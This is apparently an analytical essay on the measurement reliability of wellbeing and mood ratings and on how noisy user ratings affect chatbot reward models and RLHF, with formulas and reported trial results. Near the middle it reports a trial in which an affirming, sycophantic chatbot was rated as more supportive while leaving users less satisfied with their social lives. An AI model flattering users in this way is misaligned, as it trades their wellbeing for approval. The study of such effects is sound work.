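Life satisfaction changes more slowly than mood, so an ordinary retest is more informative. For *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures* (2007), Krueger and Schkade questioned 229 working women in Texas on two Thursdays, two weeks apart, in spring 2005. The women rated their life satisfaction on a four-point scale from "very satisfied" to "not at all satisfied". They also divided the previous day into episodes, about 14 on average, and rated how they had felt during each. From these ratings, Krueger and Schkade calculated net affect, the average of the positive feelings minus the average of the negative ones, weighted by episode length.

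The correlation between the two sessions was 0.59 for life satisfaction (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.67) and 0.64 for net affect (0.56 to 0.71). The intervals overlap so much that neither measure is clearly more reliable. Household income, by comparison, correlated at 0.96. Net affect averages dozens of ratings, while life satisfaction was a single answer. This helps explain why net affect did so well even though it described two different Wednesdays, and the women's days must have differed. Among the separate feelings, correlations ranged from 0.48 for frustration to 0.68 for affection, and feelings that depended more on the person than on the situation tended to be more stable.

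Krueger and Schkade judged these reliabilities high enough for much wellbeing research, especially for comparing group averages. Their judgment is less reassuring for a company that trains on individual ratings.

Other retests of single life satisfaction questions gave similar results. *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* reports correlations of around 0.67 between answers given 27 days apart on average. *How did the beginnings of the global COVID-19 pandemic affect mental well-being?* also gives a correlation of 0.67, for a one-question German scale after six weeks. Over these few weeks, a longer wait did not lower the correlation, which suggests that real change accounted for little of the disagreement, though the comparison is rough because the samples and answer scales differed.

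Panel studies can account for real change directly. *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) reviews two analyses by Lucas and Brent Donnellan. The earlier one used two long-running panels and estimated the reliability of a single life satisfaction question at about 0.67. The later one, published in 2012, used national panels from Germany, Britain, Australia and Switzerland, with more than 68,000 people. A standard model gave estimates between 0.58 and 0.66, depending on the country and the years. This model treats anything specific to one interview as error, even a real drop in satisfaction that year.

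To correct this, Lucas and Donnellan also used people's answers about particular areas of life, such as their health or their job. If all of a person's answers in one interview are lower than usual, a slip on one question cannot explain it. Counting this shared variation as true variation rather than error raised the reliability estimates by 16% on average. *An Existential-Humanistic View of Personality Change* gives the resulting average as 0.72, and Lucas describes the estimates as closer to 0.75.

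Whether the higher figure is right depends on what the question is for. A bad mood on the day of the interview would also lower all the answers together. Someone who wants to know how a person's life is going would count that mood as error, but a company that wants to know how its user feels tonight would want the rating to reflect it.

### The dispute over retests within an hour

*Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, a handbook chapter by Schwarz and Strack (1999), makes the best-known case against these measures. It reports that retest correlations usually hover around 0.40 and do not exceed 0.60 even when an interviewer asks the same question twice within an hour. People's lives change too little in an hour to explain this. Schwarz and Strack argue that people have no stored level of satisfaction to report, so they make up a judgment on the spot from whatever comes to mind, which differs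 each time.

Some of the evidence comes from experiments on the order of questions. When students rated their life satisfaction before saying how often they went on dates, the two answers were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.12. When the dating question came first, the correlation was 0.66. Apparently that question made the students think about dating, and they then judged their lives by it. In other experiments, finding a small coin or hearing the result of a football match changed how satisfied people said they were with their whole lives.

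Schwarz and Strack also give a reason why repeating a question might itself lower the correlation. In conversation, people try not to say the same thing twice. When two different researchers asked about happiness and about satisfaction, the answers correlated at 0.96, but when one researcher asked both questions in a row, the correlation fell to 0.75, seemingly because respondents assumed the researcher wanted two different things. Someone who hears the same question again after 40 minutes might likewise look for a new answer. A retest within an hour would then make the question look less reliable than it is, and the figure of 0.40 would be weaker evidence against it.

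Critics dispute both the number and the explanation. Schwarz and Strack's main source for the number is a 1976 book by Frank Andrews and Stephen Withey, for which Krueger and Schkade give a range of 0.40 to 0.66. *A Critical Review of Schwarz and Strack's (1999) "Reports of Subjective Well-Being"*, a post on the psychology blog Replication Index, argues that a reliability of 0.6, give or take 0.2, is typical of single questions on any subject. It also argues that scales with several questions have retest correlations above 0.8 over a month, which would be hard to explain if passing thoughts determined the answers. It adds that the strong effects of question order came from two studies by Strack, while a meta-analysis by Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi found only small effects on average. The post is openly hostile and accuses Schwarz and Strack of citing selectively, but its statistical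 objections don't depend on that accusation.

Lucas, Freedman and Cornman later tested the claim in *The Short-Term Stability of Life Satisfaction Judgments*. Their respondents rated their life satisfaction at the beginning and end of an interview of about an hour, and had also rated it in earlier years. The opening and final ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with each other. Both matched the ratings from earlier years equally well, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.50. The final ratings should have matched less well if the questions in between had pushed them away from people's usual views. The content of the interview had only small effects on the final rating.

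The new correlation is barely above Schwarz and Strack's upper limit, so the two sides now disagree more about its cause than its size. The cause matters less for reliability than one might expect. If one person happens to think of a holiday and another of an unpaid bill, and next time it is the other way round, the result is random error whatever psychological process produced it. Schwarz and Strack note that such chance events affect only a few respondents in a survey, whereas the order of the questions affects most of them in the same way, which makes it a source of systematic error.

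### What more questions buy

If most of the disagreement is random error, asking more questions should reduce it. Suppose a scale averages k questions that measure the same thing equally well and have independent errors. The true value is common to all of them, so its variance remains σ_T², while the variance of the averaged error falls to σ_Z²/k. Putting these into the definition of reliability gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

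ρ_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the reliability of one question and ρ_k the reliability of the average of k questions.

| One question | Two questions | Five questions | Ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Asking five questions instead of one raises a reliability of 0.60 to 0.88, which reduces error's share of the variance from 40% to 12%. Another five questions would remove only about half of the remaining error. A company gains more from adding questions when the original one is noisier.

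Song, Howe and Oltmanns (2023), in *Examining the Concurrent and Predictive Validity of Single Items*, analysed 5,020 reports from 45 people with anxiety or depression, who rated their feelings and symptoms four times a day for 30 days. Within persons, the reliability of single questions ranged from 0.26 for "angry" to 0.62 for "down and depressed". It averaged 0.53 for the four questions about positive feelings and 0.38 for the four about negative feelings. From these averages, the formula gives reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.71 for the two four-question scales, which match the alphas that Song and colleagues calculated. The match is almost automatic because both numbers come from the same correlations between questions, so it illustrates the formula without testing it.

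The noisier single questions were still useful. Their correlations with other scales were on average 75% as strong as those of the four-question versions, and in 27 of 29 statistical models a single question predicted how the person felt or behaved at a later report. Song and colleagues therefore recommend single questions where longer scales would burden participants too much, and a chatbot that interrupts its users places a similar burden on them.

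Asking more questions improves retest reliability less than the formula predicts. In *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being*, the five-question Satisfaction with Life Scale had a retest correlation of about 0.80, compared with 0.67 for single questions in the same survey. Starting from 0.67, the formula predicts 0.91 for five questions. One possible reason for the gap is that some people's lives changed during the month, which asking more questions cannot correct for. Another is that the errors were not independent, because people's mood affected all five answers. Michael Eid and Ed Diener, whose work Krueger and Schkade summarize, estimated that the situation at the time of answering accounts for 4% to 25% of the variance in measures of mood and satisfaction.

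Even with a reliability of 0.80, each person's score contains noticeable error. The standard deviation of the error is √(1 − ρ) times that of the scores, where ρ is the reliability. This factor is 0.45 for the full five-question scale and 0.57 for a single question, so asking five questions instead of one makes the typical error about a fifth smaller.

Retest results for the Satisfaction with Life Scale vary more than the length of the interval can explain. The earlier studies that Krueger and Schkade list found correlations of 0.83 after two weeks, 0.84 after a month, 0.82 and 0.64 after two months, and 0.50 after ten weeks. *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population* (2025) reports 0.66 after six years, and a lower figure for each of the five statements alone. Differences between the samples probably explain part of this variation. Reliability is the share of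 the variance in scores that does not come from error, so the same questionnaire, with the same amount of error in each answer, is less reliable among people whose lives are much alike.

The WHO-5 covers only the past two weeks, so anyone who fills it in again a month later is describing a different period. Real change should therefore lower its retest correlation more than that of a scale about life as a whole. The same applies to a four-question scale in the German panel, on which people report how often they felt angry, worried, happy and sad in the past four weeks. *Regional COVID-19 measures and effects on subjective well-being in Germany* (2025) reports that this scale's retest correlation was 0.54 in a small sample after four to seven weeks. That could mean that 46% of the variance in the scores is error, but a scale with a reliability of 0.80 could equally produce the same correlation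 if people's true feelings in the two periods correlated at about 0.68.

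## Why a reliable scale can still be a poor judge of single replies

A bathroom scale accurate to within a kilogram is very good for telling adults apart by weight, because adults differ by tens of kilograms, but it can't show which of them has just drunk a glass of water. Reliability depends on the comparison. The figures of 0.6 to 0.75 for single wellbeing questions come from comparing people or moments, but a company training a chatbot has to compare replies, and the same ratings can be far less reliable for that.

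### Where the variance in a rating comes from

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, extends classical test theory to scores with several sources of variation. An analyst first chooses the object of measurement, the things the scores are meant to distinguish, and then estimates how much variance each source contributes. Differences between the objects count as true variation, but whether another source counts as error depends on the comparison. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which applies the theory to scores from language models, therefore distinguishes relative reliability from absolute reliability, whose error term includes every source other than differences between the objects.

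A mood rating that a user gives after a reply has at least five sources of variance:

- Person: how high this user tends to rate, whatever the chatbot writes.
- Occasion: how this user happens to feel that evening, apart from the reply.
- Reply: how far this reply raises or lowers the ratings of users in general.
- Person-by-reply: how much better or worse the reply suits this user than it suits others.
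- Leftover error: slips of the thumb and everything else.

If the sources are independent, their variances add up:

total variance = σ_P² + σ_O² + σ_R² + σ_PR² + σ_E²

The shares in the following table are invented, but they fit the published reliabilities. If users rated their mood again two weeks later, after a different reply, only the person part would carry over, and the two ratings would correlate at 0.60. If they repeated the rating within seconds, everything except the leftover error would carry over, and the correlation would be 0.75.

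| Source | Share of variance | Comparing users | Comparing replies that went to different users | Comparing replies for one user in one sitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60% | true | error | cancels out |
| Occasion | 10% | error | error | cancels out |
| Reply | 1% | error | true | true |
| Person-by-reply | 4% | error | error | true |
| Leftover error | 25% | error | error | error |
| Reliability of one rating | | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

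Differences between users account for 60% of the variance in ratings. They make the slider good at telling users apart, but they are also the largest source of noise when a company compares replies. In the earlier example, the top-rated of 100 replies scored about 2.5 points above the average. Each source of variance contributes to that lead in proportion to its size. If each reply went to a different user, about 1.5 of those points would come from the user being generally cheerful and 0.025 from the reply.

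Differences between people also account for most of the variation in ratings of text that a language model wrote. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026) had 90 people recall five moments from the past week and rate messages encouraging exercise that a chatbot might have sent them at those moments. The participants rated 2,345 messages in total, each on 21 questions. Differences between participants accounted for 54% to 81% of the variance across the outcomes. Differences between the messages may explain some of that, because each participant saw messages about their own week, but the range is close to the 60% in the table.

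In the last column of the table, the user's usual cheerfulness and their mood that evening affect every rating equally, so neither can change which reply wins. A company should count the person-by-reply part as true variation if it wants the best reply for this particular user, but not if it wants replies that help everyone. Researchers can get much of the same benefit by having each person rate several chatbots and estimating that person's baseline. In *PRISM-X* (2026), for example, each participant rated four models in each of four subject areas, giving 16 ratings, and the analysis allowed for some participants rating higher than others overall.

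Comparing replies side by side works better for opinions than for moods. Someone who reads four replies can say which one they like best, but their mood afterwards reflects all four. To learn how one reply affects someone's wellbeing, the company has to send only that reply, so it never sees how the same person would have felt that evening after a different one.

### Averaging many ratings of the same reply

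If k different users each rate the same reply once, the Spearman–Brown formula applies, with users in place of questions. When one rating has a reliability of 0.01, it gives

reliability of the mean = 1 / (1 + 99/k)

The last column below gives the real gain from choosing the best of 100 replies. It assumes that single ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, so the replies' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.1 points.

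| Ratings per reply | Reliability of the mean | True gain from the best of 100, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.25 |

With 1,000 ratings for each of the 100 replies, the company would get nearly all of the possible gain, but it would need 100,000 ratings for a single prompt. When replies account for only 1% of the variance, even a perfect judge could improve the user's mood by only a quarter of a point.

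Such calculations are routine in educational testing. Analysts estimate the variance components for single scores, then calculate how reliable an average over more tasks or raters would be, so an examiner who finds the reliability too low can set another task. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) reports a reliability coefficient of 0.81 for two writing tasks with two human raters, and 0.71 with two AI raters.

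Averaging extra ratings reduces an error only if its source varies across those ratings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes this point about scores from language models, where averaging over repeated runs reduces the variation between runs but not the effect of a choice that stays the same in every run, such as the scoring method. For mood ratings, the fixed element could be the user. If one user rated the same reply on 100 different evenings, averaging would greatly reduce the occasion error and leftover error, but that user's cheerfulness would affect the average as much as it affects a single rating. In the example, the reliability for comparing replies across users would rise only from 0.010 to 0.015.

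Most replies never get a second rating, because a chatbot usually writes a reply once, in one conversation, and the user usually doesn't rate it. Even research datasets contain few repeat ratings. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), a large set of people's ratings of chatbot replies, has only 40 cases in which at least two participants rated exactly the same response to the same prompt. A reward model can pool ratings of similar replies, but that is different from averaging 1,000 ratings of one reply.

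### Why before-and-after scores help less than expected

One way to correct for cheerful users is to ask about their mood before and after the conversation and subtract the first rating from the second. This removes each user's usual level, but the difference contains the error from both ratings. Similarly, if you weigh someone before and after they drink a glass of water, the difference has twice the error variance of a single weighing.

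Suppose the two ratings each have variance σ² and reliability ρ, that their errors are independent, and that they correlate at r. The variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − r), and the error in it has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). The rest is true change, so

reliability of the difference = (ρ − r) / (1 − r)

If ratings taken before and after a conversation each have a reliability of 0.8 and correlate at 0.7, the reliability of their difference is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. Error makes up only a fifth of the variance in each rating, but two thirds of the variance in the difference. Subtracting one rating from the other removes most of the true variation, because a user who was happier than others before the conversation is usually happier afterwards too. If the ratings correlate at 0.75, the reliability of the difference falls to 0.20.

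The average change can still be easy to measure when the reliability of the difference is low. If a conversation raised everyone's mood by exactly half a point, users' true changes would not vary at all, so the reliability of the difference would be zero. A survey of enough users would still detect the half-point rise. Low reliability is a reason not to read much into one user's change.

Comparing replies is harder than comparing how much users changed. Suppose a rating has a variance of 100, of which the reply contributes 1. If the ratings before and after the reply have a correlation of 0.7, the difference between them has a variance of 60, so the reply's share rises from 1% to 1.7%. Of that 60, 40 is error and 20 is true change, but 19 of the 20 comes from other things that affected the user's mood between the ratings, such as a friend's text message. The company can do slightly better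 by subtracting only 70% of the first rating's distance from the average, which reduces the variance to 51 and raises the reply's share to 2.0%. If the correlation is below 0.5, subtracting the full first rating adds more variance than it removes, so the company would do better to ignore that rating than to subtract it in full.

### How large the reply's share could be

The 1% in these examples is an assumption. To estimate the real share directly, a company would have to send the same replies to many users. Randomized trials provide an indirect estimate, because they show how much people's wellbeing differs when researchers give them different chatbots or different conversations. Researchers often report the gap between two groups in standard deviations, written d. If the groups are equally large, their averages lie d/2 on either side of the overall average, which gives a variance of d²/4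 between groups and 1 within them:

share of variance = d² / (d² + 4)

A gap of 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call small, therefore corresponds to a share of 1%.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Participants answered 90 questions about their mood and wellbeing before the conversation, right after it and two to three weeks later, and the researchers combined the answers into one score. Right after the conversation, the change in wellbeing was 0.09 units lower among people who had discussed a problem. At follow-up the gap was 0.02 units, and the data were consistent with no difference. About three quarters of the people who had discussed a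 problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

If one unit of this score is about one standard deviation, as is usual for such scores, the immediate gap corresponds to 0.2% of the variance. Scores from different sessions correlated at 0.89 or higher, so subtracting the first score removes most of the differences between people, and the conversation then accounts for about 1% of the variance in changes. A chatbot company could not expect scores this consistent from a mood slider, and few users would answer 90 questions before and after a chat.

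*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that longer exposure did not produce larger effects on wellbeing. The researchers adjusted the internal activations of a Llama model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. At the end, the warm and cold versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations in their effect on emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 in their effect on social health (−0.02 to 0.10). Even the upper ends of these intervals correspond to only 0.06% and 0.25% of the variance.

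The warm versions did improve people's mood right after a conversation, by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale compared with the cold ones, but this benefit shrank over the month. If such ratings have a standard deviation of about 20 points, the difference between warm and cold versions explains 0.4% of their variance. This is the most relevant result for a mood check-in.

Two trials from 2026 found somewhat larger effects on people's social lives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some used no chatbot, and the rest discussed personal topics every other day with a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them. Those with the affirming chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral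 one, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The researchers had preregistered this measure as exploratory, so the result needs repeating.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the two-week group relative to the one-day group, and the researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or wider wellbeing. Among the 442 people who answered again two weeks after the trial, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

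| Trial | Comparison | Outcome | Gap in standard deviations | Share of variance with equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Personal problem or hobby, one chat | Wellbeing right after | about 0.09 | 0.2% |
| Luettgau and colleagues | The same | Wellbeing after 2–3 weeks | about 0.02 | 0.01% |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm or cold chatbot, four weeks | Emotional health | 0.00 | 0% |
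| Kirk and colleagues | The same | Social health | 0.04 | 0.04% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Affirming or neutral chatbot, three weeks | Social satisfaction | 0.20 | 1.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | Loneliness | 0.10 | 0.25% |

Chatbots that aim to improve wellbeing have had some success, but the measured effects are small. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial at several universities, found that loneliness fell faster over the semester among students in the treatment group, with a standardized coefficient of −0.03. Positive feelings also improved, but negative feelings did not. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, more than watching YouTube did and about as much as talking to a human stranger. This immediate effect could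 well exceed the figures in the table. But the experiments compare using a companion with not using one, whereas a company choosing between replies needs to know how much the effect of one reply differs from that of another.

For a single reply, 1% is therefore probably too high. The trials compared whole conversations, often weeks of them, and several used chatbots that researchers had designed to be very different. A hundred candidate replies from one chatbot would probably be more alike. If a conversation accounted for 1% of the variance and its ten replies contributed equally and independently, each reply would account for 0.1%, and the company would need about 1,000 ratings per reply to reach a reliability of 0.50.

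The problem is worse for questionnaires about longer periods. Anderson and colleagues call it a credit-assignment problem, in which feedback on any one reply gets sparser and noisier as the outcome gets further away. If 200 replies together explained 1% of the variance in a user's WHO-5 score, each would explain 0.005% on average.

The trials might also understate the share, for three reasons. They measured average effects, so a style that helped some people and hurt others could appear to do nothing. Replies also differ in ways that no trial varied, such as the quality of their advice. And most participants came from the general population, while one reply may matter much more to a person in crisis. These possibilities could raise the share for some prompts, but they give a company no reason to assume it is large for every prompt.

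A chatbot's affirming style affects people's opinions of it much more than their wellbeing. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people rated the support they had received in a single conversation. The affirming chatbot scored 0.54 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for emotional support and 0.73 higher for esteem support, which means the difference between the chatbots explained 7% and 12% of the variance in those ratings.

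*Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) provides a rougher estimate, from users of an assistant that guides people through manual tasks. Three annotators read transcripts and rated them from the user's point of view. Their ratings correlated at 0.70 with one another but at only 0.24 with the users' own. This suggests that the qualities readers can agree on in a transcript account for about 6% of the variance in users' satisfaction, or about 8% after correcting for noise in the annotators' ratings.

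A company that switched from mood ratings to opinions of the reply would thus compare replies more reliably. But it would be measuring something other than wellbeing, since the affirming chatbot that people rated as more supportive also left them less satisfied with their social lives.

### Rare reactions

Users can also express an opinion by leaving a heart, but on Meta's assistant they do so on only about 0.1% of messages, as Han and colleagues report. If a heart counts as 1 and no heart as 0, the label has variance p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a heart. Here that variance is about 0.001. Suppose replies differ a lot in how much people love them, so that their true chances of a heart have a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, half the average chance. The variance between replies is then 0.0005², only 0.025% of the total. About 4,000 users would have to see the same reply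 before its heart rate had a reliability of 0.50.

Companies can more easily compare whole chatbots, by randomly assigning users to one of two versions and counting hearts in each group, or arm. Let the heart rates be p₁ and p₂. A two-sided test at the 5% level counts a gap as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of passing the test, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The number of messages needed in each arm is therefore

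n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

To detect a 10% relative rise in the share of messages that get a heart, from 0.10% to 0.11%, a company needs about 1.6 million messages per arm. One arm would collect about 1,600 hearts and the other about 1,760. The gap of 160 hearts is about 2.8 times its standard error of 58. To detect a 5% rise, the company would need about 6.4 million messages per arm, because halving the rise roughly quadruples the number of messages needed.

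Meta's test that found a 9.7% rise used a million messages per arm. The result was significant, with a p-value of 0.034, but the 95% confidence interval ran from less than 1% to almost 19%. At that sample size, a true rise of 10% has only about a 59% chance of producing a significant result, because the observed rise must be at least 9%. A company that releases only the versions that pass such a test will therefore tend to overestimate small improvements, through the same selection effect that inflates the score of the best of 100 replies.

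The formula also treats every message as independent, as Han and colleagues did in their calculation, although Meta assigned users rather than messages to the arms. Some users leave hearts often and others never do, so ten messages from one user contain less information than ten messages from ten users. If each user sent ten messages and the labels on one user's messages correlated at 0.05, the company would need 45% more messages than the formula gives.

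## What a reward model averages out and what it keeps

A reward model averages out some of the noise in single ratings, but not all of it. Training selects on the reward model's scores, and the model is fitted to many ratings. Han and colleagues, for example, used a million labelled replies. With so many users, the text message that cheered one person up and the slip of the thumb that lowered another's rating should cancel out. They would with unlimited data, but with the data companies have, some of the error stays in the reward model, and it is the same error each time the model scores a reply.

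### Why random flips leave the order intact

Suppose that careful raters would prefer reply A to reply B with probability p, but that each label independently comes out reversed with probability ε. A label then favours A if a rater preferred A and the label is right, or if a rater preferred B and the label is reversed:

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

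Random flips therefore shrink every preference's distance from 50% by the same factor. If 30% of the labels are reversed, the factor is 0.4, and a 90% preference appears in the data as 66%. But the factor stays positive as long as fewer than half of the labels are reversed, so the reply that most raters prefer still wins most of its recorded comparisons.

The fitted scores also keep the same order if the company compares every pair of replies equally often. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model sets the scores so that each reply's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, and flips pull all the win counts toward the average without changing their order.

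*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves a more general result for symmetric losses, where the loss on a label and the loss on its reverse always add up to a constant C. If a reward function has an average loss of L on clean labels, and each label is then flipped with probability ε, its expected loss becomes (1 − ε)L + ε(C − L) = (1 − 2ε)L + εC. When ε is below 1/2, this rises with L, so the reward function that does best on clean labels also does best on noisy ones. The proof doesn't cover the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which is not symmetric.

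According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), a reward model needs only to rank replies correctly, not to predict exact probabilities. That is true of best-of-n, but in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the size of the scores also matters. The optimum depends on the ratio r/β, so shrinking the scores to 40% of their size has the same effect as making β 2.5 times as large. Noisier labels shrink the scores and so move the chatbot less at the same β.

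Labels can still rank replies correctly even when far more than half of some labels are wrong. Nearly every reply that a user of Meta's assistant loved has no heart. But if users left a heart on 1% of the replies they loved and on no others, a reply that twice as many users loved would still get twice as many hearts. This holds only if the rate is the same for every kind of reply. Users tend to leave hearts when they say a warm goodbye, which suggests that the rate differs, and more data would not correct for that.

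### What remains with finite data

How much error averaging removes depends on how many ratings bear on a particular feature of the replies, not on the size of the whole dataset. Suppose a company has a million mood ratings with a standard deviation of 1 point, and its chatbot has 1,000 occasional habits, such as suggesting a walk or closing with a proverb, none of which affects mood. If each habit appears in 400 rated replies, the average rating of those replies has a standard error of 1/√400, or 0.05 points. The habit with the highest average rating will, by chance, seem to raise mood by about 3.24 standard errors, or 0.16 points. If the reward model adds up these apparent effects, a reply that combines the ten highest-rated habits will score about 1.3 points too high.

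This is the same selection effect as in the best of 100 replies, but the error now lasts longer. When the company rated each reply directly, a lucky error affected only one rating. If the 400 users who got a proverb happened to be cheerful, the reward model will overrate proverbs in every conversation. Scoring a reply again won't average out the error, because the model will give it the same score. Over thousands of training steps, each update can make the overrated habits a little more common.

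The estimation error is random in that a new set of ratings would have favoured different habits, but within one trained model it behaves like systematic error. Only new ratings reduce it, and the company needs four times as many ratings to halve it.

Reward models can vary even when they are trained on the same data. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences between assistant replies, and changed only the order of the training examples. In one pair, one reply refused to give out a singer's home address and the other gave it. The ten models scored the refusal higher by 9.16 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.99. For two almost equivalent replies about a running routine, the average gap was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.22, so the order of the training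 examples largely decided which reply a model ranked first. Training each model on a different set of ratings would presumably have produced more variation.

### From reliability to wrong labels

The reliability of a rating determines how many comparisons come out wrong. Suppose a label simply records which of two replies got the higher rating. The difference between their true effects has variance 2σ_T², and the difference between their ratings has variance 2(σ_T² + σ_Z²). The correlation between these two differences is √ρ. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation r have the same sign with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π, so

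P(correct label) = ½ + arcsin(√ρ)/π

The arcsine comes from the angle between two lines. Each pair of replies can be drawn as a point on a plane, scattered around the origin with all directions equally likely. The true difference is positive on one side of a line through the origin, and the difference in ratings is positive on one side of a second line through the origin. The angle between the lines is arccos(√ρ). A label is wrong if its point falls in either of the two wedges between the lines, which together make up arccos(√ρ)/π of the circle. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, give an integral for the same quantity and solve it numerically, but the integral reduces to this formula.

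| Reliability | Wrong labels | Votes per pair for a 95% chance of a correct majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 17% | 5 |
| 0.50 | 25% | 9 |
| 0.24 | 34% | 23 |
| 0.17 | 36% | 35 |
| 0.01 | 47% | about 660 |

The last column assumes every pair has the same error rate. The last two rows use the previous section's invented reliabilities for comparing replies within one user's sitting (0.17) and across users (0.01). At 0.01, the labels are only slightly more accurate than chance.

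The averaging objection still has some force. Judging by the votes needed, a million comparisons at a reliability of 0.01 contain about as much information as 13,000 at a reliability of 0.50. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) notes that OpenAI trained WebGPT's reward model on about 16,000 comparisons. A company with millions of mood ratings might therefore be able to train a usable reward model. But if a reply accounts for 0.1% of the variance in ratings rather than 1%, 49% of the labels will be wrong, and the same million comparisons will contain only about as much information as 1,300 at a reliability of 0.50.

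Errors of this kind cluster on close pairs, unlike uniform random flips. If two replies differ by d in their true effects, the chance of a wrong label is

P(wrong label) = Φ(−d / (√2·σ_Z))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a reliability of 0.50, the label is wrong 47% of the time for replies 0.1 standard deviations of true effect apart, 24% for replies one standard deviation apart, and 2% for replies three apart. Most of the mistakes therefore do little harm, because they confuse replies that are almost equally good. The Bradley–Terry model also expects close pairs to be near coin flips, so it can fit such errors without a correction.

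Two things limit this advantage. The top candidates in a large best-of-n sample tend to be close in quality, so the labels that could separate them are among the least reliable. And when rating reliability is very low, even wide gaps in quality produce many wrong labels. At a reliability of 0.01, two replies three standard deviations apart get the wrong label 42% of the time.

### How often raters contradict themselves

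Researchers can estimate how noisy people's opinions of replies are by showing them the same pair again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared replies to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 68% of cases. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one reply "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Errors that cluster on close pairs would produce this gap, but with so few cases it could also be due to chance.

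If both judgments contain independent normal error, the two differences correlate at ρ rather than √ρ, so

P(same choice twice) = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

An agreement of 68% then implies a reliability of about 0.54, with 24% of labels wrong. If every pair instead had the same error rate ε, the person would choose the same reply twice with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², and ε would be 20%. Both error estimates may be too high for these pairs, since a second answer of "about the same" did not count as agreement. They may be too low for ordinary pairs, because the researchers picked pairs with substantial differences.

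Agreement between different people is similar. Wang and colleagues cite 73% among OpenAI's labellers and 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. By the same formula, 20% and 28% of labels would differ from the raters' shared opinion, but some of those differences reflect real disagreement about what makes a good reply rather than error.

Numerical ratings can vary just as much. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, compared the scores that the same person gave to near-identical items in the PRISM dataset. In 20% of 683 pairs, the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with the same greeting three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. A greeting gives people little to have an opinion about, so averaging many such ratings may produce a precise number that contains little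 information.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency is partly directional and so would not average out. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points higher on average than the other half. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale's upper limit may explain part of this, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

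### Tests with deliberately flipped labels

Shen and colleagues reversed random shares of the labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the altered data. They report that accuracy held up until 30–40% of labels were reversed. With 30% reversed, the models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy, depending on the model and dataset.

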